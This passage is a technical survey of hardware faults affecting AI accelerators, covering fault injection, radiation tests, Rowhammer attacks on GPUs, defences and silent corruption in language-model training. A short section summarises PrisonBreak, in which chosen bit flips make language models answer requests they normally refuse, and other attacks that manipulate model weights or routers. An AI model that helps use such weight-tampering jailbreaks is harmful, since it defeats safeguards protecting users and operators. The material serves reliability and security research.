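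The second incident occurred on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down while cruising on autopilot. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators based on preliminary US data, reports that the event lasted 4 to 5 seconds and probably happened while the aircraft was switching between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation, gives a height loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

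Airbus then announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* that around 6,000 aircraft needed a software fix. Fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December, according to SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre.

Radiation has not been proven to be the cause. The newsletter Visual Approach found no intense solar radiation in space-weather data for the day of the incident, and notes that a strong radiation storm two weeks later led to no reported aircraft problems. Asianet Newsable reports that radiation experts instead suspect a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. Such particles also arrive when the sun is calm, so the space-weather data are evidence against a solar storm but not against a particle strike in general. A strike may also leave no damage for investigators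 to find.

The computer's role is also unsettled. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reports that Airbus's preliminary assessment called an ELAC malfunction a "probable" contributing factor. The NTSB's preliminary report describes a concern with the ELAC's software design as only a possible contributing factor.

Airbus told operators to go back to an older version of the ELAC, which for most aircraft meant only a change of software. Older software can't reduce the number of particle strikes, so the change makes sense if the older version handles corrupted data better, or if the newer one contains a mistake unrelated to radiation.

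### Checks and how they fail

A *range check* rejects impossible values. If the robot's top speed is 1,500 mm per second, the motor controller can reject a command of 2,048. It would accept the wrong command of 1,024, because the robot is sometimes allowed to drive at that speed.

A *rate check* limits how fast a value may change. If the robot's speed can't increase by more than 200 mm per second in one cycle, the controller can reject a jump from 0 to 1,024, but a jump from 0 to 128 still passes, as does slow sensor drift. The check can also reject correct data. When a person steps out from behind a shelf, the distance to the nearest obstacle may drop from 4 metres to 1 metre between two frames. A filter that treats this drop as a spike and keeps the old value would hide the person from the robot.

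*Frame counters*, the sequence numbers on the camera's images, work only if the camera itself writes the number into the frame. If the receiver adds the number, a frozen image gets a new one each time. Counters also return to zero after their highest value, so a 4-bit counter shows no gap when exactly 16 frames are lost.

The program can also check directly for freezing by comparing each frame with the previous one, because random noise means two raw images from a real sensor are almost never identical. But many systems write frames alternately into two memory areas, so if the camera stops, the program may keep reading the same two frames in turn, each different from the one before it. Comparing each frame with several earlier ones detects this repetition.

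A *checksum* is a short number that the sender calculates from the data and the receiver recalculates. A common type, the cyclic redundancy check, uses the remainder of a special binary division. A 16-bit remainder has 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 randomly garbled messages passes the check.

Where a checksum is calculated and checked matters more than its length. Suppose the robot's command passes through a gateway between two networks, each with its own checksum. The gateway confirms that the message arrived correctly, but a bit then flips in its memory, and it calculates a new checksum for the wrong speed. With *end-to-end protection*, the program that creates the command calculates the checksum and the motor controller checks it just before use, so the controller can detect the changed speed. Designers usually include a counter and an identifier so that the controller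 can also reject an old command or one meant for another motor. As with ECC memory, these checks don't help if the value was wrong before the checksum was calculated. The mislabelled data on the Qantas flight would have passed if the air-data unit had calculated the checksum after the mix-up.

Images are harder to protect with checksums because the image processor deliberately changes almost every pixel, which invalidates a checksum from the sensor chip. Engineers can instead send a known test pattern through the path and compare the result with the expected one. This test finds a permanently damaged link, but it misses a transient error in the next real frame, and it usually doesn't test the light-sensitive cells.

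*Comparison between different sensors* can catch plausible errors that the other checks miss. If the camera image freezes, the lidar still shows the person coming closer. But with only two sensors, the program may be unable to determine which one is wrong, and strong light can disturb both. Possenti and colleagues add that combining sensors can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. The robot may then run on one good sensor for weeks, until that one fails too.

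The model's own confidence is not a good substitute for these checks. Steimers and Schneider recommend models that estimate their uncertainty, but they warn that one common measure, the distance from the boundary between two classes, means little for inputs that resemble few of the training examples. Corrupted images are often such inputs.

After detecting a fault, the system needs a *fallback state*. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that moves to a safe state while a person checks an uncertain result. The warehouse robot can usually just stop. Its stop signal should not depend on the faulty path, so many machines use brakes that a spring closes when the power fails. This protection can still fail if the spring breaks, or if false alarms stop the robot so often that staff switch off the check. Stopping is not always safe. A car in the fast lane of a motorway needs enough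 working sensors and computing power to reach the hard shoulder, and an aircraft has to keep flying.

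## Measuring vulnerability with fault injection and radiation tests

The share of faults that cause harm depends on the chip, the model and the task, so engineers have to measure it for each system. In *fault injection*, they deliberately introduce errors and record their effects. In a radiation test, a particle beam causes the errors in a real chip.

### From an injected fault to a failure rate

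A fault-injection campaign for the warehouse robot could follow these steps:

1. Define the harmful outcome, for example that the robot brakes too late for a person in its path.
2. Choose a *fault model*, a description of what the fault does. It might flip one bit once, or hold one wire at 0 for the whole run.
3. Choose locations and times at random, in proportion to physical exposure. A buffer with twice as many bits should get twice as many bit flips.
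4. Record a fault-free run on the same inputs. It is worth repeating this run, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order each time and give slightly different results without any fault.
5. Inject one fault, run the program and check that the injection really took place.
6. Classify the outcome as masked, detected, hung or silently wrong, and separate harmless wrong outputs from harmful ones. A hang needs a time limit, which Tung and colleagues set at twice the normal running time.
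7. Repeat until the sample is large enough, then multiply the harmful share for each kind of fault by the rate of that fault.

The definition of an error in the first step strongly affects the result. Chai and colleagues count every changed token as a silent error, even if the new text means the same thing. *PVF* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts only correct predictions that become wrong. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

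For the last step, the fault rates below come from the earlier estimate for the robot, and the harmful shares are invented.

| Fault | Fault rate | Harmful share | Rate of harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle strike in the accelerator's logic | 200 FIT | 1% | 2 FIT |
| Particle strike that defeats ECC | 160 FIT | 5% | 8 FIT |
| Permanent fault in the accelerator | 160 FIT | 60% | 96 FIT |
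| Permanent fault in the camera electronics | 60 FIT | 50% | 30 FIT |
| Total | 580 FIT | | 136 FIT |

An engineer who injected only the effects of particle strikes would find 10 of these 136 FIT.

A protective measure can lower the share of faults that cause harm and still make a program fail more often. Suppose it cuts the share from 2% to 1.5% but doubles the running time. Twice as many faults then strike each run, so the program fails 1.5 times as often as before. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) found widespread mistakes in how researchers interpret the results of tests on protected programs, even in papers from renowned conferences.

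### Circuits, instructions or tensors

The engineer can inject a fault at several levels, and the more realistic levels are much slower.

| Where the fault goes | Realism | Speed | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wire or storage element in a simulated circuit | High | Extremely slow | The behaviour of large models, which take too long to simulate |
| A register used by an instruction on a real GPU | Medium | Fast enough for small language models | Most faults in schedulers and other control circuits |
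| A weight or activation in the model's software | Low | Close to normal | Wrong addresses, skipped work and most crashes and delays |

Circuit-level tests need the chip's design, which manufacturers rarely publish. Some researchers use simulators that model a GPU's main components instead of every gate. Chai and colleagues point out that these can still be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU and usually represent old designs.

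Chai and colleagues flipped register bits with NVBitFI, a tool that intercepts a program's instructions on a real GPU. Much of the work took about 1,750 GPU-hours. The experiments measured what happens after a register bit flips, but not how often a particle strike would flip that bit rather than hit something else.

Tensor-level tools need only the model, so engineers can use them before the accelerator exists, as Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) note in *TreeFI*. But a test that changes only weights and activations would have missed the wrong addresses that Chai and colleagues found.

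Some teams combine circuit-level and software-level simulation. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Special Session*, simulated an accelerator's circuits for only the first layer of two image networks and ran the remaining layers in ordinary software. Each fault took about a minute to simulate for 100 images. This method suits a transient fault, which occurs once, but it misses the errors that a permanent fault would also cause in later layers.

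### Three million hours of simulated faults

Most injection studies flip one random bit. Tung and colleagues instead examined how a faulty circuit affects the output. They used the gate-level description of a data-centre GPU, which lists its logic gates and the wires between them, and held one wire at a time permanently at 0 or 1 (a *stuck-at fault*).

They then ran 63 small programs that added numbers, multiplied them or multiplied matrices in various formats. The campaign took over three million simulator-hours. About 25,000 of the tests ended in silent data corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang. The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values.

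| Wrong value in the output | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Plus or minus infinity | 0.62% |
| Not a number (NaN) | 0.39% |

These are percentages of wrong values, not of faults. Silent cases produced an average of about 24,000 wrong values each, so faults that erased large parts of the output may dominate the figures. Tung and colleagues conclude that checking for infinities and NaN may catch only a small subset of silent errors. But one NaN among thousands of wrong values is enough to trigger such a check, so the share of faults it catches could be well above 1%.

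The faults also tended to change several bits at once. Among the wrong values that were not zero, infinite or NaN, single-bit changes made up at most 40%, whichever part of the GPU contained the fault. In Alibaba's defective CPUs, they made up 72% to 98%. Flips were most common in the lowest bits and rarest in the exponent, which the researchers attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents. A random flip in an FP32 number hits the exponent a quarter of the time, so tests that flip bits at random probably produce too many enormous values.

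Injecting single random flips also produces too few wrong values. A GPU uses the same circuits for many threads, so one fault can corrupt the output at regular intervals. Tung and colleagues found patterns that repeated every 16 positions for faults in the Tensor Cores and every 4 positions for some faults in the ordinary arithmetic units. If every 16th number in a row of 4,096 is wrong, the row contains 256 errors, whereas a single random flip produces one.

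The researchers propose drawing errors from these measured patterns to keep the speed of tensor-level injection. The program would divide a tensor into blocks that match the GPU's groups of threads, then choose zeros, special values or bit flips in the proportions found for a particular circuit and number format. Tyagi and colleagues apply circuit-level faults to language model training.

One limit of the study is that a stuck-at fault is always present, while a slow circuit fails only occasionally. Tung and colleagues argue that most local faults spread along the same paths and so leave similar patterns. Their argument is plausible for the shape of the corruption, but it doesn't establish how often a slow circuit would fail. The patterns also don't apply to particle strikes, which the researchers consider easier to represent as bit flips in memory.

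### Vulnerability factors

The *architectural vulnerability factor* (AVF) of a hardware structure is the probability that a fault in it makes the program's output wrong. A branch predictor, which predicts the instructions a program will run next so the processor can start them early, has an AVF of zero because a wrong prediction only slows the program without changing its output.

Jiao and colleagues at Meta adapted this idea to AI models. Their *parameter vulnerability factor* (PVF) is the probability that corrupting a particular parameter, or a random one in a chosen group, makes the model's output incorrect. If D of N injections turn a correct output into an incorrect one, the PVF is D/N.

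The main test used DLRM, a recommendation model that predicts whether a user will click on something. Its embedding tables store rows of numbers for categories such as products. A small neural network called the bottom network processes numerical inputs, and another, called the top network, combines everything into a prediction. The team ran a million injections for each value.

| Part of DLRM | One flipped bit | 128 flipped bits | 128 pairs of neighbouring flipped bits |
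|---|---|---|---|
| Top network | 0.4% | 40% | 50% |
| Bottom network | below 0.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Embedding tables | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |

Each prediction reads only a few rows of the embedding tables, so a flipped bit there usually has no effect. Every prediction uses the top network, and few calculations come after it that could mask an error.

Meta explains the 0.4% as four incorrect inferences in every 1,000. This assumes a new bit flip in the top network for every inference, so it is not the error rate of a working system. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The PVF would be 0.4% if one flip in 250 made every prediction wrong and the others had no effect, in which case most faulty systems would work perfectly and a few would be useless. It would also be 0.4% if every flip made one prediction in 250 wrong.

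A part with a high PVF may still cause few failures if it is small, because small parts have fewer faults. In LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the first layer had the highest PVF but only 150 weights, compared with 30,720 in the largest layer, so memory faults would hit the largest layer about 200 times as often.

Meta used PVF when designing its own AI chip, MTIA, to decide which data to protect. Bit flips in the indices that select rows of the embedding tables were among those that could corrupt the output or produce NaN.

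### How many injections are enough?

The number of random injections needed for a chosen margin of error is

n = z² p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the harmful share, e is the margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The engineer doesn't know p in advance, but p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. For a margin of one percentage point, the worst case is therefore

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604

*Statistical Fault Injection* noted that researchers testing complex circuits chose random samples of faults without stating how confident they could be in the results, and it proposed calculating the sample size instead. The total number of possible faults hardly affects how many must be injected. A circuit with a million possible faults needs 9,513 injections, and one with 112 billion needs 9,604.

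A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide to be useful if only about 0.1% of injected faults are harmful. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 percentage points in that case takes about 384,000 injections.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Angione and colleagues report 38,500 inferences run with a fault, with a margin of error of 5% at 95% confidence. They ran 100 images for each fault, so the sample contains 385 different faults, which is the number the formula gives for a five-point margin. In one of the networks, about 2.5% of the inferences went wrong. The actual margin around that result is about 0.16 percentage points if all the inferences are independent, and about 1.6 points if only the faults are independent.

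Engineers can save injections by dividing the possible faults into groups. Bires and colleagues group the values in each layer so that flipping a given bit changes all the values in a group by a similar amount. If W is a group's share of all values and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how severe the change is, the group receives injections in proportion to

W × √(r(1 − r))

Common groups with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most injections. The program then weights each group's result by W, so the extra injections don't distort the average. Compared with an earlier method, this reduced the number of injections by an average factor of 44.9 for activations and 11.2 for weights. Bires and colleagues use only single bit flips and leave open how realistic such flips are.

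#### When nothing goes wrong

If a share p of injections cause harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent injections is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on p, just as 3/T is for the fault rate after T fault-free hours. After 9,604 injections without harm, the upper bound is still about 0.031%.

Meta's embedding tables show why the bound matters. Their PVF was below 0.0001% in a million injections, which means fewer than one wrong output. Presumably there were none, so the upper bound is 0.0003%. The paper's figures imply that the tables hold about 540 million parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as the top network. If every parameter is equally likely to suffer a flip, the tables suffer about 1,700 flips for each one in the top network. That one flip would cause 0.004 wrong outputs on average, and the 1,700 flips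 could cause up to 0.005. The test therefore can't rule out that the tables cause more wrong outputs than the top network.

Neither bound covers kinds of fault that the engineer left out of the sample. Suppose 9,604 random flips in the robot's weights cause no harm, but a tenth of all real faults strike the scheduler. If every scheduler fault were harmful, the overall harmful share would be about 10%, over 300 times the bound of 0.031%. Injecting a few hundred faults into the scheduler would reduce this uncertainty, whereas another million weight flips would not. Random samples also rarely include the few worst bits, which an attacker would search for.

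### From a particle beam to a field rate

A beam test avoids having to choose a fault model, at least for particle strikes. The engineer runs the program on a real chip in the beam and counts the errors. Dividing the count by the *fluence*, the number of particles that passed through each square centimetre, gives the *cross-section*, which acts as the chip's effective target area:

cross-section = errors / fluence

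Multiplying the cross-section by the natural particle flux gives the rate in the field. At sea level in New York, about 13 high-energy neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour. If a chip makes 10 errors at a fluence of 10¹⁰ neutrons per cm², its cross-section is 10⁻⁹ cm² and its error rate is

10⁻⁹ × 13 × 10⁹ = 13 FIT

A beam of a million neutrons per square centimetre per second delivers as many neutrons in one hour as a chip in New York would receive in about 32,000 years. This conversion works only if the beam's neutrons have similar energies to natural ones. The beam must also be weak enough that two strikes rarely disturb the same run.

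#### Google's TPU test

Google's Suncatcher project explores data centres on satellites, where radiation is much stronger than on the ground. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues tested Google's Trillium TPU and its host computer with 67 MeV protons. They expect a shielded TPU in orbit to absorb 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

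| Event | Dose per event | Events per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in the TPU | 14.4 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10.4 |
| Memory error in the TPU that ECC could not correct | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Host crash or reboot linked to its memory | 400 rad | 0.4 |
| Host crash or reboot linked to its processor | 450 rad | 0.3 |
| TPU system crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

The TPU's memory first behaved irregularly after 2,000 rad, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested. Silent errors came mainly from the arithmetic circuits, control circuits and on-chip memory. The program's data was sometimes wrong even though ECC reported no uncorrectable error.

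Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a TPU performing one inference per second would make about one silent error per three million inferences. They think this rate is probably acceptable for inference but say the effect on training needs more study. Their concern about training is reasonable, because 10,000 such TPUs training one model in orbit would together produce a silent error about every six minutes.

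The silent errors correspond to a cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip. At New York's neutron flux, that would give roughly 80 to 120 FIT. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the test used protons rather than neutrons, and the protons lost energy in a heatsink and circuit board before reaching the chip. Google converted its results only to orbital conditions.

#### Thirty-nine birds

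One particle strike can corrupt many inferences in a row. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The accelerator repeatedly classified ten images in blocks of 100 inferences. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird.

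The answers kept arriving at the normal speed, and the operating system's log showed no related error. The power readings were normal, and the memory had passed a test before the block began. The wrong answers stopped only when the block ended and the program reloaded the accelerator as scheduled. Memon and colleagues count the 39 wrong answers as one event, because counting each separately would overstate the event rate by a factor of 39.

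The test produced one other silent event and seven interruptions, which required anything from restarting the program to cutting the power. All nine events occurred with a wide beam that also hit the memory and other parts of the board, and none with a narrow beam aimed mainly at the processor. This does not prove the memory was responsible, because the team used the wide beam later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

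For silent errors, it is uncertain even whether the beams differ. The narrow beam caused none at a fluence of about 1.64 × 10¹⁰ protons per cm², so the upper bound on its silent-error cross-section is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². The estimate for the wide beam, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², is below that bound.

### What a beam test misses

A beam test usually involves only a few chips, so its results almost always come from healthy ones. At Alibaba's rate of one defective processor in about 2,800, a test of three chips would include a defective one about 0.1% of the time.

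Angione and colleagues report that recent studies closely link silent errors to small delay faults, in which a signal arrives slightly too late. In their simulated tests of a floating-point unit, the combined factory-style tests missed 0.6% of the stuck-at faults but 3.9% of the delay faults. A particle strike does not reproduce a permanently slow path, so a chip with a low cross-section in beam tests may still have one.

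Fault injection and radiation tests also largely leave out ageing. A high radiation dose damages a chip, but not in the same way as years of heat and heavy computation. Engineers can inject simulated delay faults to estimate how much harm they cause, but how often they occur has to be measured on chips in service or in tests that accelerate wear.

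## Allowing for faults caused on purpose

The estimates so far multiply the rate of a fault by the share of random faults that cause harm. Neither number applies when an attacker causes the faults. The attacker decides when and how often they occur, so they have no natural rate in FIT. The attacker can also choose faults that do harm, so a model that goes wrong after 0.1% of random bit flips may go wrong after nearly every chosen one.

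In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan compared random and deliberately chosen bit flips in image classifiers with weights quantised to integers. In ResNet-18, which has about 93 million weight bits in 8-bit form, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Thirteen chosen flips lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The researchers simulated the flips in software and assumed that the attacker knew the weights.

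### Disturbing memory, voltage and timing

The cells of a memory chip are arranged in rows. Accessing one row makes a little charge leak from the cells in neighbouring rows. The memory refreshes every row many times a second, normally long before the leak matters. But if a program accesses the same row often enough between two refreshes, a nearby cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This is called *Rowhammer*. An attacker can cause it without physical access to the machine, as *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) points out. Memory protection doesn't block the accesses, because the program reads only its own data.

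Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb. In tests on processor memory, the lowest number of accesses that flipped a bit fell from 139,000 in the DDR3 generation to about 10,000 in DDR4.

An attacker can also lower a chip's supply voltage or speed up its clock to cause the same kind of timing error as a worn circuit, but at a chosen moment. This usually requires physical access or control of the chip's power management. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock and colleagues caused such errors on Intel processors using only privileged software. ECC memory does not protect against the arithmetic errors that result.

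### GPUHammer

Also in 2019, Hong and colleagues simulated attacks on floating-point image classifiers in *Terminal Brain Damage*. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight could cut a model's accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of the weights were vulnerable. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused such flips in the GDDR6 memory of a real GPU, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They assumed that the attacker and victim took turns using the GPU, that the attacker could run ordinary programs on it, and that ECC was off.

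The researchers hammered four banks (sections of a memory chip) and found eight bits that flipped. They found none on an A100, which uses HBM, a different kind of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. They used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers with FP16 weights. Two hit the top exponent bit and cut accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

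These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each with the model moved so that the flip hit a different weight. Using the worst result would exaggerate the effect of a random fault, but it is a fair measure of an attack, because an attacker can keep trying. Eight attempts were enough to remove, on average, more than 99% of the original accuracy.

Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising customers to switch on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the advice covered several generations of workstation and data-centre GPUs, and that nobody was actively exploiting the weakness. Nvidia added that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (The Hacker News, 2025). Lin and colleagues found that ECC on the A6000 takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs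 by 3% to 10%, which helps explain why some operators leave it off.

### From a damaged model to a captured computer

A GPU keeps its *page tables*, which record where each program's data is, in the same memory as the data. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer on a real A6000 to corrupt these tables. An ordinary program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including another program's language-model weights. It could also take control of the host computer through weaknesses in Nvidia's driver. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reach the host's memory. Schneier relays in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that these two work only if the IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a device may access, is off. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on, but all three attacks need ECC to be off.

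With this access, GPUBreach changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, and their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have detected the attack, because it changed the library's code and not the weights.

The researchers had also tried changing branches at random, and 1,000 attempts found none that harmed all the models. The library code contained 5,436 candidate branches. If only one of them had this effect, 1,000 random attempts would miss it about 83% of the time. The 3/n rule would correctly put the share of such branches below 0.3%, but an attacker needs only one, and a directed search found one in less than two hours.

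#### When ECC stops being enough

ECC can correct only one flip per block of data, so it works well only while flips are rare. If an attack scatters n flips at random over a bank with m blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

n² / 2m

GPUHammer caused two flips per bank, which makes a double flip extremely unlikely. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) used a more effective memory access pattern and caused an average of 23,597 flips per bank on an RTX A5000 with ECC off. A bank on that GPU has about 4.2 million blocks of 16 bytes, so the formula predicts 66 double flips per bank, or about 265 in the four banks tested. The researchers found 306, along with two triple flips, which ECC can miss or "correct" to a wrong value.

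| Attack | Flips per GB on the A6000, ECC off | Strongest result on the A6000 | Protection switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruins image classifiers | None |
| GeForge | 18 | Takes over the host | None |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Takes over the host | IOMMU |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Takes over the host | None |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Takes over the host | ECC and IOMMU |

The teams caused real flips in every case, but they extrapolated the rates per gigabyte from a few banks. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that GPUThor takes over the host on four GPU models with ECC on. The researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave them no option to enable ECC.

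With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each one makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. An attacker could keep the GPU out of service about a quarter of the time. Repeated errors also trigger a report that the GPU is defective, so an operator might replace the card without looking for an attacker.

Taking over the host was harder. It took about four days of preparation on a machine the attacker did not share with other users. With the IOMMU on, the takeover relied on a triple flip, and the researchers found only one such flip on the A6000 while ECC was on. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, so they could use double flips too, but only with the IOMMU off.

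Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer ones with GDDR6. A clean test would put an upper bound on the risk from random faults while the hardware stays the same, but not on the risk from attacks, because attackers can improve their methods. On the A6000, the number of flips per bank rose from 2 to 14,311 in about a year.

### Language models

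Chosen bit flips can also make language models answer requests that they normally refuse. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson, Woo and colleagues did this with at most 25 flips. Lin and colleagues list such jailbreaks among the demonstrated results of Rowhammer on GPUs. By contrast, the random faults that Rubey and colleagues injected into agents barely changed the average success rate of malicious instructions. The comparison with *PrisonBreak* is only rough, because the two studies measure different kinds of misbehaviour.

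*TFL* (2026) limits its attack on language models to 50 flips. The researchers tested the memory modules in their own machine and found about 5.5 million bits that Rowhammer could flip, roughly half only from 0 to 1 and the rest only from 1 to 0. Even with that many, an attacker can't change whichever weights they choose, because they would need to know which bits in the victim's memory can flip, and in which direction, and would have to get the model's weights into the right places.

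Routers are a particular weakness of mixture-of-experts models, though they are so small that random faults rarely hit them. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* targets the routers and tries to make the model generate text endlessly. The router therefore belongs near the top of the list of parts to protect against deliberate faults, even though it accounts for a small share of random failures.

### Defences and their costs

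Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), which supports a network of shared research computers, Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. It also recommends data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem.

Error monitoring is more useful against Rowhammer than against defective arithmetic circuits, because hammering usually causes many correctable errors before it causes a harmful one. But Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger error-correcting codes can correct more flips per block, but they use more memory and bandwidth.

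#### Refreshing memory sooner

More frequent refreshes leave an attacker less time to disturb a row. A program on the A6000 can access rows in one bank almost 500,000 times between refreshes, and the most sensitive bit in the GPUHammer tests flipped after about 12,300 accesses to a nearby row. To keep every row below that number by refreshing alone, the memory would have to refresh about 40 times as often. If refreshing took 3% of the memory's time today, it would then take about 120%, which is impossible.

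Memory chips therefore detect heavily used rows and refresh only their neighbours. The chips can track only a few rows at a time, and all five attacks got past this defence. A newer method, *per-row activation counting*, removes this limit by keeping a count for every row. Another, *refresh management*, gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes when a bank is busy. Both need support in the memory hardware, so an operator can't add them to the GPUs discussed here. Nobody has yet established how much they would slow a GPU.

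#### Separating users

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each user a separate part of the memory, and its confidential-computing mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer. Lin and colleagues expect both to stop one user from flipping another's bits with GPUHammer, because the two users' data no longer share a bank. The GPUBreach team lists the effect of both features on its attack as unknown. That attack corrupts the page tables of the attacker's own program, so separating users may not stop it. The team suggests that the driver keep page tables away from ordinary data.

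Giving every customer a whole GPU is also expensive, and it doesn't help if the customer runs malicious code. The warehouse robot doesn't share its accelerator, but a software package downloaded for it could still contain an attack. Controlling which programs may run on the robot is probably more important than dividing up its memory.

#### Checking and encrypting the weights

A program can calculate a checksum of the weights when it loads them and repeat the calculation later. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, which an A6000 can read in about 18 milliseconds. Checking once a second would therefore use about 2% of the memory's bandwidth, but the model could use a wrong weight for up to a second before the check found it.

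An attacker who can write to memory may also replace the checksum. A *message authentication code* prevents this if the attacker can't read the secret key needed to calculate it. The check must cover more than the weights, since GPUBreach ruined models by changing program code. Lin and colleagues say that authentication codes on the page tables would fully stop their attack.

Memory encryption mainly keeps data secret, and its effect on bit flips depends on the method. Some methods combine each data bit with one bit of a secret sequence, so a flip in the encrypted data flips the same bit of the weight. Others encrypt blocks of 16 bytes, and a single flip turns the whole block into random bits when the GPU decrypts it. The attacker can no longer choose the new value, which should prevent subtle manipulation. But the block holds eight 16-bit weights, each with an even chance of getting a 1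 in its top exponent bit, so at least one will almost certainly become far too large. Block encryption without an authentication code could therefore make it easier to ruin a model with a single flip.

#### Tampering without a fault

An attacker who can write to the memory can change a model's weights without causing a fault. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium did this on an Nvidia platform through a data-centre management chip that could already read and write the memory, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Nvidia replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block this route. ECC and extra refreshes would not help, because the memory correctly stores what the attacker writes.

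## Assessing the damage to a training run

During training, even a wrong activation can do lasting damage, because it can change the weights from which the run continues.

### One training step

Suppose 16 accelerators train a language model to predict the next token. Each holds a full copy of the model and reads different text, an arrangement called *data parallelism*. One step works as follows:

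1. *Forward pass.* Each accelerator computes the activations layer by layer and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. *Loss.* The program takes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and averages it over all tokens. If p is 0.035, the loss is 3.35. Many researchers report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 28.6.
3. *Backward pass.* Starting from the last layer, each layer computes one gradient for its weights and one for its inputs. The layer before it continues from the input gradient.
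4. *Exchange.* The accelerators average their weight gradients, so all 16 end up with the same numbers.
5. *Clipping.* The program calculates the *gradient norm*, the square root of the sum of all squared gradients. If the norm exceeds a limit, the program shrinks every gradient by the same factor.
6. *Update.* The *optimiser*, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, changes each of them slightly. From time to time, the program saves a checkpoint.

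An error in the forward pass can fade before it reaches the loss, for the same reasons as in inference. But a wrong activation still enters a weight's gradient even if it hardly changes the prediction, because that gradient is the weight's input activation times the gradient of its output, summed over the tokens. An error in the gradient of a layer's input spreads to the earlier layers.

Averaging gradients across 16 accelerators reduces an error in one of them but spreads it to every copy of the model. If one accelerator's gradient is too large by 0.8, the average that all 16 copies use is too large by 0.05. If the wrong value is infinity or NaN, the average will also be infinity or NaN.

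If an accelerator makes an error after the exchange, while updating its copy of the weights, the copies no longer match. A program can detect this by comparing their checksums. The comparison can't reveal an error from before the exchange, because all copies then contain the same wrong value. Later checkpoints contain it too, so restarting from one of them brings the damage back.

### What defective servers did

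In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they silently computed wrong results. The researchers trained identical models on each defective server and on a healthy one at the same time. The compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy servers produced identical results and any difference came from a defect.

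To find errors inside the layers, the researchers overwrote the defective server's results with the healthy server's after each part of a layer. Twelve of the 15 servers produced errors in this test. On the worst one, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers in the forward pass were wrong, but on ten of the 12, fewer than one in 60,000 were. The errors often came in bursts.

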